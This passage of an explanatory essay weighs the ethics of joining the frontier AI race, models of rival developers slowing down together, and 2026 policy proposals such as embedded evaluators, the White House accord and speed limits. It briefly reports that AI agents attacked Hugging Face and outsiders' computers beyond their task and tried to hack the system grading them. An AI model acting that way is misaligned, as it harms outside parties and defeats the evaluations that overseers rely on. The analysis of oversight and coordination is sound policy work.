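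A further objection is that acting this way can be unfair to others. Glover thinks that someone who stops helping to push a car treats the others unfairly, because they have to push harder. He thinks someone who doesn't vote burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, answers that unfairness may be wrong even if it burdens nobody. A developer that races while others hold back is unfair by either standard, since it takes customers that the others gave up.

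### Dirty hands, rotten compromises and complicity

An action can be justified and still wrong the people it harms. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), the political theorist Michael Walzer imagines a newly elected leader who opposes torture but learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings. The leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who may know where the bombs are. Walzer thinks a good leader might give this order, but would know that it was wrong, feel guilty and owe some kind of penance. Walzer would have much less trust in a leader who felt no guilt.

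If Walzer is right, a developer that had good reasons to join the race may still wrong the people it endangers without their consent. Its position is also weaker than that of the elected leader, whom voters at least chose to act for them. Most people whom AI could kill have no vote in the country where developers train it, or any say in the companies.

Some compromises may be wrong whatever they achieve. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls an agreement rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one that rules by cruelty and humiliation. He holds that nobody should ever make such an agreement, even for peace, but that many other compromises are acceptable, including some unfair ones.

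Few concessions in the AI race come close to this definition, though helping a government watch and control its whole population might. Anthropic's refusal to supply AI for mass domestic surveillance worked like one of Margalit's absolute limits, because the company gave up a contract over it while accepting a great deal of other military work. Anthropic had once presented its promise to pause as a similar limit, but later traded that promise away.

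A developer can also compromise on its means or on its purpose. Accepting money from a government it distrusts compromises its means, while training a model without the safeguards it considers necessary seems to compromise its purpose, if that purpose is to make AI safe. But if it defines its purpose as lowering the world's total risk, almost any concession that keeps it in the race counts as a compromise on means. A company that wants its limits to hold therefore has to state them as actions it will not take, as George would.

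In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin discuss people who help someone else do wrong. One of their cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Leaders of the genocide controlled the camps and took some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in November 1994, while other sections stayed longer because the refugees needed doctors.

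Lepora and Goodin think a helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly they act, how much they contribute, and whether they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Help can count as a contribution even if the wrong would have happened without it. An aid agency that is easy to replace may therefore still be complicit, but can be right to stay if it does enough good.

A frontier developer builds its own AI, while an investor, a chip maker or a company that rents out computers assists in somebody else's project. If building the technology is wrong, the developer is the main wrongdoer and can't claim the lesser blame of a helper. Among the developer's employees, someone who makes training faster contributes more to the danger than someone who looks for dangerous behavior, though both help the company compete.

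### What builders and abstainers owe

Nate Soares, writing as So8res, says he is not sure whether it is moral for a developer to build a technology that threatens everyone if it could do so more safely than its rivals. He also asks whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. He is confident only that the developer has the duty described earlier, to change the circumstances that force the choice.

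This duty resembles the penance in Walzer's account, but outsiders can check whether someone fulfills it more easily than whether someone feels guilt. Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders fall short. In a September interview, Amodei was asked whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Soares says that Amodei changed the subject, and that the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Someone fulfilling this duty would probably have used the question to warn a large audience. But one interview is limited evidence, and Amodei has since called for laws that would slow his own company.

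The hardest test would be a rule that made everyone safer but made Anthropic lose its position. Zarkesh worries that the company would struggle to support such a rule because its leaders see its lead as good for the world. If so, their reason for entering the race weakens the duty that Soares says comes with entering.

People who abstain are also responsible for the consequences they can foresee. Alexander objects that people who consider it a duty to stop unilaterally have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Glover makes a similar complaint about Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that lies may come into the world, but not through me. Anyone who follows it regardless of the results avoids taking part in wrongdoing, but other people may suffer as a result. Glover compares this attitude to that of an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out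 of hell by an onion, and she falls back when she kicks away the others clinging to it.

Another of Williams's examples shows how strong this reply can be. Jim, a traveler, meets soldiers who are about to shoot 20 captives. Their captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but objected to utilitarians who find the answer obvious. So even Williams, the best-known defender of integrity, did not think it always outweighs other people's lives.

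Critics of AI companies often compare building AI to murder. If several people are already planning to kill Bob, it is still wrong to join in with a plan that is a little less likely to work. The comparison fits a developer that adds another source of danger, but it fits less well if the developer takes the place of a more dangerous rival, as Jim takes the place of the soldiers. Whether a new company adds to the danger or replaces a more dangerous rival is a question of fact.

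Mowshowitz says those who keep building AI need "a damn good reason". That seems fair when a mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk. In one heading he goes further and calls building AI this dangerous "deontologically evil", meaning wrong as a matter of duty. If that is right, better results alone would not be a good enough reason to build it.

Alexander has since defended his position with analogies to choosing a lesser evil. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, describes them as analogies to supporting the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction, and finds the position deeply distasteful. The lesser-evil argument works better for supporters than for founders, because supporting an existing company, like voting for the less bad of two candidates, doesn't add another competitor.

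### Joining Anthropic despite doubts

Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, accepts most of the critics' premises. He thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe.

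Carlsmith also rejects part of Amodei's case for building AI. He doesn't think its medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger of developing superintelligence. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else might develop it anyway. His position therefore depends much more on that argument than Amodei's, and would lose its main support if governments could stop everyone from developing superintelligence.

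He gives two reasons for joining. The first is that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because frontier companies can do some useful things that others can't, such as providing credible evidence of danger. When he imagines the world without Anthropic, he feels worse about it. He admits that this judgment depends on what the company's staff would do otherwise, and that he is less sure of the conclusion than he would like to be.

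The second reason is that a person can do good inside a harmful organization. Carlsmith grants that employees usually strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm unless their own work pushes the other way. He thinks some safety researchers' work does. He helps write Claude's constitution, and he takes seriously a different objection to that job, which is that most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys such documents.

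One commenter wrote that Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. This suggestion raises Glover's point about the useful work a person gives up by taking a job. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he keeps the details private, so readers can't judge that part of the decision.

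He took some precautions against becoming dependent on Anthropic. He can write publicly about AI without its approval unless the subject is his own work there, and he intends to keep enough money that he could comfortably leave. He also thinks the company may one day have to drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. In a footnote, he says he is wary of counting on it to do good things that would cripple its business. If the decisions that matter most would do that, his first reason for joining becomes much weaker.

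### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

A traditional answer to "someone else will do it" is to ask what would happen if everybody did it. Glover rejects this test, relying partly on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a fair test has to describe the whole situation. A weapons scientist would then ask what would happen if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally able person would otherwise take it. Nothing would change, which is the premise of the original excuse.

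A newer version of the argument is meant to avoid this problem by looking at how people reason. If two developers think in the same way about the same facts, each can expect the other to reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for both. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" in 1983.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose the rival either reasons exactly as A does, and so makes the same choice, or races whatever A does. If A races, it gets 2 in either case. Holding back gives A 4 if the rival reasons the same way and 0 if it doesn't, so holding back is the better choice when the chance that they reason the same way is above one half. On the ordinary analysis, racing is better whatever that chance is, because A's choice doesn't cause the rival's.

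The argument weakens as the number of developers grows. If A has four rivals, each 80% likely to reason as A does, the chance that all of them do is 41%. If one racing developer is enough to cancel the benefit, holding back is worth only 1.64. Carlsmith uses a similar objection to deny that the argument requires Anthropic to shut down. Some developers' stated beliefs and intentions suggest that they would race regardless, so Anthropic can learn nothing about their choices from its own. But if those developers are far behind, the leaders could still gain a lot of time by stopping together.

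People may also reason less alike than they suppose. Hofstadter wrote to 20 friends, many of them scientists, and offered them a prisoner's dilemma for real money. He hoped they would all see the argument and cooperate, but 14 defected.

The argument probably applies better to employees than to companies. A few chief executives with different investors and temperaments may have little in common, but many people who worry about AI and consider joining a careful developer have read the same essays and weigh the same reasons. If each joins because one more employee seems to make no difference, together they supply much of the company's staff. Each should therefore ask whether it would be good for all of them to join. A researcher with an unusual reason for joining should count only the others who share it.

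Vitalik Buterin makes a related criticism of the plan for safer companies to stay ahead. He thinks AI circles in the San Francisco area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, though he says he has only medium confidence in his argument. A plan that works only when the right people follow it gives everyone else a reason to resist. A rule that strangers and rivals could also accept requires less trust, but someone still has to persuade them to follow it.

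### What would remain if the facts were settled

People would disagree less in many of these disputes if they knew what a developer would change by joining or leaving the race. The table separates the factual part of each dispute from the moral part.

| Dispute | What evidence could show | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | Whether a rival would do the same thing, as fast and as carelessly | Whether that excuses the person who does it |
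| Total risk | Whether joining makes a catastrophe less likely | Whether one may create a danger in order to reduce a larger one |
| Compromise | Whether a concession buys any safety | Whether some concessions are wrong at any price |
| Complicity | How much each person's work contributes | How much blame a useful or reluctant helper deserves |
| Similar reasoners | How alike developers' decisions are | Whether a choice should reflect decisions it doesn't cause |

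Suppose everyone agreed on the figures in the earlier break-even example, which leave out any effect on speed or on rivals' behavior. The cautious developer's entry cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 30% to 26.25%, but that includes a 3.75% chance that its own AI causes the catastrophe. A consequentialist would tell it to join. Someone who believes it is wrong to build a machine with that chance of killing everyone would still refuse, and further evidence about AI would not change their mind.

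If the same people would be in danger either way, and the developer's joining would reduce the danger to each of them, their consent would matter less, because most might agree if someone could ask them. In practice, nobody knows how large the risks are with or without the developer. A developer that relies on its own estimate is deciding for billions of people who might have judged the risk differently and cannot overrule it.

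## Can rival developers slow down together?

If all the leading developers slowed down together, a cautious one would no longer have to choose between racing and falling behind. But each could still gain by speeding up while the others kept to the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study whether two profit-seeking developers could overcome this problem without a government to enforce a deal. In their model, the developers watch each other and can change speed at any time, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues each team chooses its level of safety once.

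### A race in which developers can respond

Each developer picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A year of racing adds one unit of capability. The safety threshold is the most capability that existing safety research can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Once that developer passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both developers' profits.

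Each unit of capability raises a developer's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both race, each developer's profits therefore grow at α − β a year. If both pace, keeping exactly to the threshold, each developer's profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but neither faces any risk.

Suppose the developers discount future profits at a rate *r*, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ per year. Starting level with each other at the threshold, each developer's future is worth the following number of years of current profit:

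- 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace
- 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race

For example, if *r* = 0.2, α − β = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/0.15, or 6.67 years of profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.1 + λ), where λ is the hazard. Both developers are better off pacing once the hazard exceeds 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year. At a hazard of 0.08, racing is worth 5.56 years of profit.

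Pacing is an equilibrium here because each developer sees immediately what the other is doing. If one speeds up, the other does too, so the first gains no lasting lead and ends up with 5.56 instead of 6.67. It isn't enough that both do better by holding back, since that is also true in the prisoner's dilemma, where neither holds back.

But racing can also be an equilibrium at the same hazard. If a rival will race whatever happens, a developer level with it removes no danger by slowing down, because the rival crosses the threshold just as soon. A developer slightly ahead can gain a short period of safety, but only by giving up its lead. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, that cutoff is 0.10.

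| Hazard in the example | Equilibria | What Fudenberg and Koh prove |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing | Always racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium do level developers pace along the threshold forever |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing and pacing | Both strategies are equilibria |
| Above 0.10 | Only pacing | The pacing strategy is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

These proofs cover only strategies that depend on the current levels of capability and safety. If strategies can also depend on past behavior, racing is guaranteed to be the only outcome at low hazards only when the developers discount the future heavily enough, which they don't in this example. The label "only pacing" also slightly overstates the theorem, which rules out always racing but not every other strategy.

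The middle region resembles the assurance game described earlier, in which the result depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.04, so developers have reason to pace at lower levels of danger than before.

Cooperation is harder if capabilities are already well beyond the threshold. The developers then have to pause until safety catches up, and in the meantime they get no growth and still bear the risk. At a hazard of 0.08, pausing is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 19 months. If it is longer, even two developers that trust each other completely prefer to race.

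That result is uncomfortable for people who think safety is far behind. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and if he is right, profit alone may not persuade developers to wait that long. However, the developers in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about harm to others.

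### Hidden capabilities

A developer can cheat more easily if its rivals don't know what it has built. In another version of the model, there is a fixed delay before a new AI system earns money, adds risk and becomes visible to the rival. A developer that races in secret during the delay builds a lead that its rival can't undo by racing later.

In the example, when the hazard is above 0.10, pacing can continue despite a delay of any length. At a hazard of 0.08, the longest delay it can withstand is 5.6 years. That limit falls to about 17 months at 0.06 and about three months at 0.052. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the hazard is barely high enough to justify pacing.

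The numbers are invented, but delays of months are realistic. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models for about four months before general release. Hidden models can also be dangerous before their developer deploys them, which this version leaves out. In 2026, for example, AI agents attacked outsiders' computers from inside developers' own test environments.

### What a common rule achieves

Gan also uses the model of three racing developers to compare a joint slowdown with one developer slowing down alone. In the model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard enough. The table shows how this requirement arises at the racing pace.

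| Reason to hurry | Hazard reduction needed for one more month |
|---|---|
| Earlier profits are worth more | 0.25% |
| The developer ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds | 0.50% |
| An earlier arrival improves its chance of winning the prize | 7.5% |
| Total | 8.25% |

Waiting a month costs a developer 0.25% of the value of its future profits. Because the developer counts only a third of the hazard, the total hazard must fall three times as much to justify the wait as it would if the developer counted all of it. This gives the first two rows. For the last row, Gan assumes that the prize is half of the industry's final value and that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

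A rule that slows all three developers equally leaves their chances of winning unchanged and makes them take the whole hazard into account. Only the 0.25% still counts against delay. Developers deciding jointly would therefore accept a month's delay for one thirty-third of the safety benefit that a racing developer requires.

In Gan's model, one developer slowing down alone lowers the risk of catastrophe much less than all three slowing down together. When all three race, they spend half their compute on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one of them cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three cut their share to almost nothing, it falls to about 6%, or to 4.1% if they also raise safety research from 5% of their compute to 25%.

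The best common rule in the model is close to a complete stop, with only 0.06% of compute going to capability research. A rule that could delay the final result by at most a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe less, to 47%. The benefit also depends on how dangerous the race is. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the best common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

Gan finds that complete openness could replace a rule. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would choose the pace that was best for all of them. Real developers publish late and keep their most valuable methods secret. Immediate publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan's model leaves out.

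### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did more than any other accident to start the current negotiations. In Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so he has an interest in how people see the incident. But he also says that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic, and he cites an investigation by METR.

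Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident can make pacing possible where only racing was before, if it convinces developers that the hazard is higher than they thought. This works only if each developer also believes that a disaster at a rival would hurt it too.

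According to Fudenberg and Koh, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter, dated July, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The signers requested the means to slow down together but did not commit to using them.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
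2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. The second needs the rest of the industry and the third needs other governments, though Amodei did not insist on a strict order. He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

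Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon expressed support for pacing. On September 29, the White House brought much of the industry together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

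- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and that stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open whether these measures will later become law, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement.

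Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and a developer still gains just as much by going faster. Better audits might lead developers to do more safety work, but the model suggests they would respond by racing harder. If all three raised safety research from 5% of compute to 25%, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, a much smaller improvement than a common rule on speed would bring.

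This prediction comes from a model that doesn't assess how well audits work. The accord could also help in a way Gan doesn't measure, because developers that already have independent auditors could later use them to check whether they are keeping to a limit on how fast they develop AI.

### Checking a rival's progress

Embedded evaluators address the problem of hidden capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of an evaluator that could shorten the delay before a rival learns about a developer's internal model. A developer might want this out of self-interest, because a rival has less reason to race if it can see that the developer is pacing itself.

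Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a bank can't send its supervisors away, and they can order it to change what it does. An evaluator that a developer invites in depends on the developer for access and has no power to stop a training run.

By late November, embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic, according to Amodei. The most informative result of inside access so far is METR's estimate of how much the company had sped up. Rivals learned of the speedup within months, but they have to trust METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence to avoid helping them.

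An evaluator could avoid some of this conflict by publishing a measure of a developer's progress without revealing the developer's methods. The perplexity losses that OpenAI recently decided to publish could serve this purpose. If a model gives the correct next piece of a text a geometric average probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model might reach 7. Perplexity tends to fall smoothly as developers use more compute or find better methods, so a sudden drop would reveal a jump in capability.

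Developers could use such a measure to set a limit, for example by agreeing not to train a model below a certain perplexity before a certain date. They would have to measure perplexity on the same text, which none of them had used in training, and adjust for differences in how models divide text into pieces. An embedded evaluator could run this test so that no developer would have to trust a rival's figures.

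The measure's weakness is that it covers only pretraining. Developers now gain a great deal from later reinforcement learning, and some of the most worrying behavior of 2026 appeared at that stage. A limit on pretraining loss would push developers to spend more on reinforcement learning, and would help whichever developer was relatively better at it.

### What to limit

On November 30, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed different kinds of limits. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They combined these limits, which Lotz describes as evolving, with shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models.

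A limit on AI capability leaves developers free to race until they reach it. If the limit is far above today's models, it won't slow developers over the next year, when they may be automating much of their own research. If the limit rises over time, the result depends on who raises it and why. A limit that rose only as safety research advanced would closely resemble the threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

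Amodei wants the law to regulate the process as well as the result. His November essay names five elements for federal legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
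- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release and also internal training or use, through a defined procedure.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give them roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
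- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The fourth element is the most concrete limit on speed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own. Suppose developers produce a new frontier model every 120 days and can't start on the next until they can use the latest one. A 14-day wait would slow them by about 10%, and a 90-day wait by 43%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

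A waiting period also needs a definition of "much more capable". If only large improvements triggered the wait, developers could avoid it by making many small ones. The fifth element would prevent this by limiting total progress, but it would need an agreed measure of capability and a way to decide how fast progress can safely be. Amodei has not settled either question, and he calls the proposal an early outline.

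The table compares the main proposals with four obstacles to a joint slowdown: verification, antitrust law, developers outside an agreement, and China.

| Proposal | Obstacle it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Verification | They can't stop a developer, and it may redact what they publish |
| Published pretraining loss | Verification | Progress from later stages of training |
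| White House accord | Verification, through outside audits | It has no speed limit or penalties |
| Ceiling relative to human intelligence | None directly, though it offers developers a shared limit | How to measure it, and the race below it |
| Federal law on testing and speed | Antitrust law, and American developers that would not join voluntarily | Developers beyond the reach of American law |
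| Export controls and stronger security | China catching up during a slowdown | Whether China would slow down as well |
| Incident hotline with China | Communication with China | It neither limits nor verifies anything |

### Antitrust law

An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination helpful for pacing are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

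A safety motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI developers that privately agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument.

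Regulators and courts have good reasons to be suspicious when rivals agree to slow down. In 1969, the American government accused the largest carmakers of agreeing to hold back technology for reducing pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. An agreement to develop something slowly can protect the public from a danger, but it can also spare companies the expense of competing, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which purpose it serves.

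Agreeing on safety standards carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to limit the speed of development. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, officials judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by the rule of reason. But Gan also cites a law firm's warning that the regular meetings in the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. Because the accord doesn't limit speed, it is weaker as a safety measure but easier to defend in court.

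In Gan's model, a speed limit would move compute from research to customers. Customers would get more service from existing AI models but would wait longer for better ones, so it is unclear whether they would lose overall. A court might accept this argument under the rule of reason, but a developer that relied on it would take a large legal risk.

Developers have safer ways to slow down than agreeing with one another to do so. A company can restrain itself on its own, as Anthropic did when it committed to embedded evaluators. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that limits them all, and the Supreme Court has generally protected such lobbying from antitrust liability since a 1961 case about railroads. If Congress passes the law, developers only have to obey it and don't need an agreement among themselves. This is a strong argument for legislation even if every leading developer sincerely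 wants to slow down.

### Developers outside the agreement

A law would also bind American developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Amodei himself makes this argument in a passage that Stanton quotes, warning that a single company that does not cooperate could endanger everyone even if the others operate safely. A voluntary agreement is only as safe as the least careful developer with a dangerous model, and new companies can enter the race after the others have signed. In Gan's model, developers also spend more of their compute on capability research as their number grows, from 11% with two developers to 50% with three and 95% with four.

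Developers in other countries are harder to bind to an agreement. Suppose the American leaders are six months ahead of an outsider and slow to half speed while the outsider keeps racing. The outsider catches up after 12 months. By then the leaders have made only six months' worth of progress, so the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. If they slow to a quarter of full speed, the outsider catches up after eight months, and the delay is still six months. However much the leaders slow down, they can't delay the frontier by more than their lead.

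Slowing the outsider gives the leaders longer to go slowly before it catches up. If a shortage of chips holds the outsider to three quarters of full speed, and the leaders go at half speed, it needs 24 months to catch up. By then the frontier is 12 months behind where it would have been at full speed. If the outsider can't go faster than half speed, it never catches up. Amodei's proposal to combine domestic limits with restrictions on China fits this logic. He would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, deny Chinese companies remote access to data centers, protect model weights and methods from theft, and crack down on distillation.

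Pacing might also slow some developers that haven't agreed to it. A developer that advances largely by imitating the best American models will have less to copy if those models improve more slowly. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress depends on copying. If it depends mostly on their own research, an American slowdown will do little to hold them back.

Amodei wants to keep export controls on China while seeking cooperation on safety, though the controls may make an agreement with China harder to reach. A government that sees them as an attempt to keep it permanently behind has less reason to accept a limit on its own developers. But the controls also give the United States something to offer in talks, and without them China might see no need to negotiate.

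Governments have made a small start on cooperation. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for steps toward an AI-incident hotline with China. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, without requiring either to slow down. Trump has resisted going much further. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down calls for cooperation despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping.

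Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. If so, a treaty could work without goodwill, but only if each country could detect cheating quickly and believed that a disaster could ruin it too. Large data centers are hard to hide, which makes cheating easier to detect, but a country could still secretly use a more efficient training method to advance faster without building anything new. Fudenberg and Koh also mention proposals to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers. Such a threat might deter cheating, but a mistaken accusation could then start a conflict.

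### Who gains, and who decides?

Some critics suspect that pacing would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz for the concern that government intervention would preserve incumbents' profits. Amodei's case for coordination gives this suspicion some support. He wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

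How far this is true depends on the design of the limit. If every developer has to slow down by the same proportion, as under Gan's common rule, the leader stays in front. If the limit applies only at the frontier, followers can continue at full speed until they reach it. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up. A frontier-only limit would set the leader back far more than its competitors, so a leader's support for it would be better evidence of sincerity.

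Testing and evaluation raise a different problem because they cost money. A company with Anthropic's revenue can easily pay for evaluators, but a start-up might not be able to. Lawmakers could limit this burden by applying the rules only to the most capable models, although training one already costs more than most start-ups can raise.

Karpf objects that the head of an AI company should not have the authority to decide how fast the industry moves, even if the chosen pace is a good one. The White House accord leaves that decision with companies, and Trump has presented self-policing as its main achievement. The heads of the same companies would also meet to write the safety standards their auditors use.

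By November, Amodei partly agreed with this objection. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his proposals would let the government block a model inside his own company. But a government also needs people who understand what it is regulating, and most of them work for the developers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it is important to have AI expertise "that is not owned by AI companies". Without it, officials would depend on the developers to tell them what pace is safe.

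Congress may take up these questions when Democrats gain control of both houses in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has said AI will be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate on safety. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.
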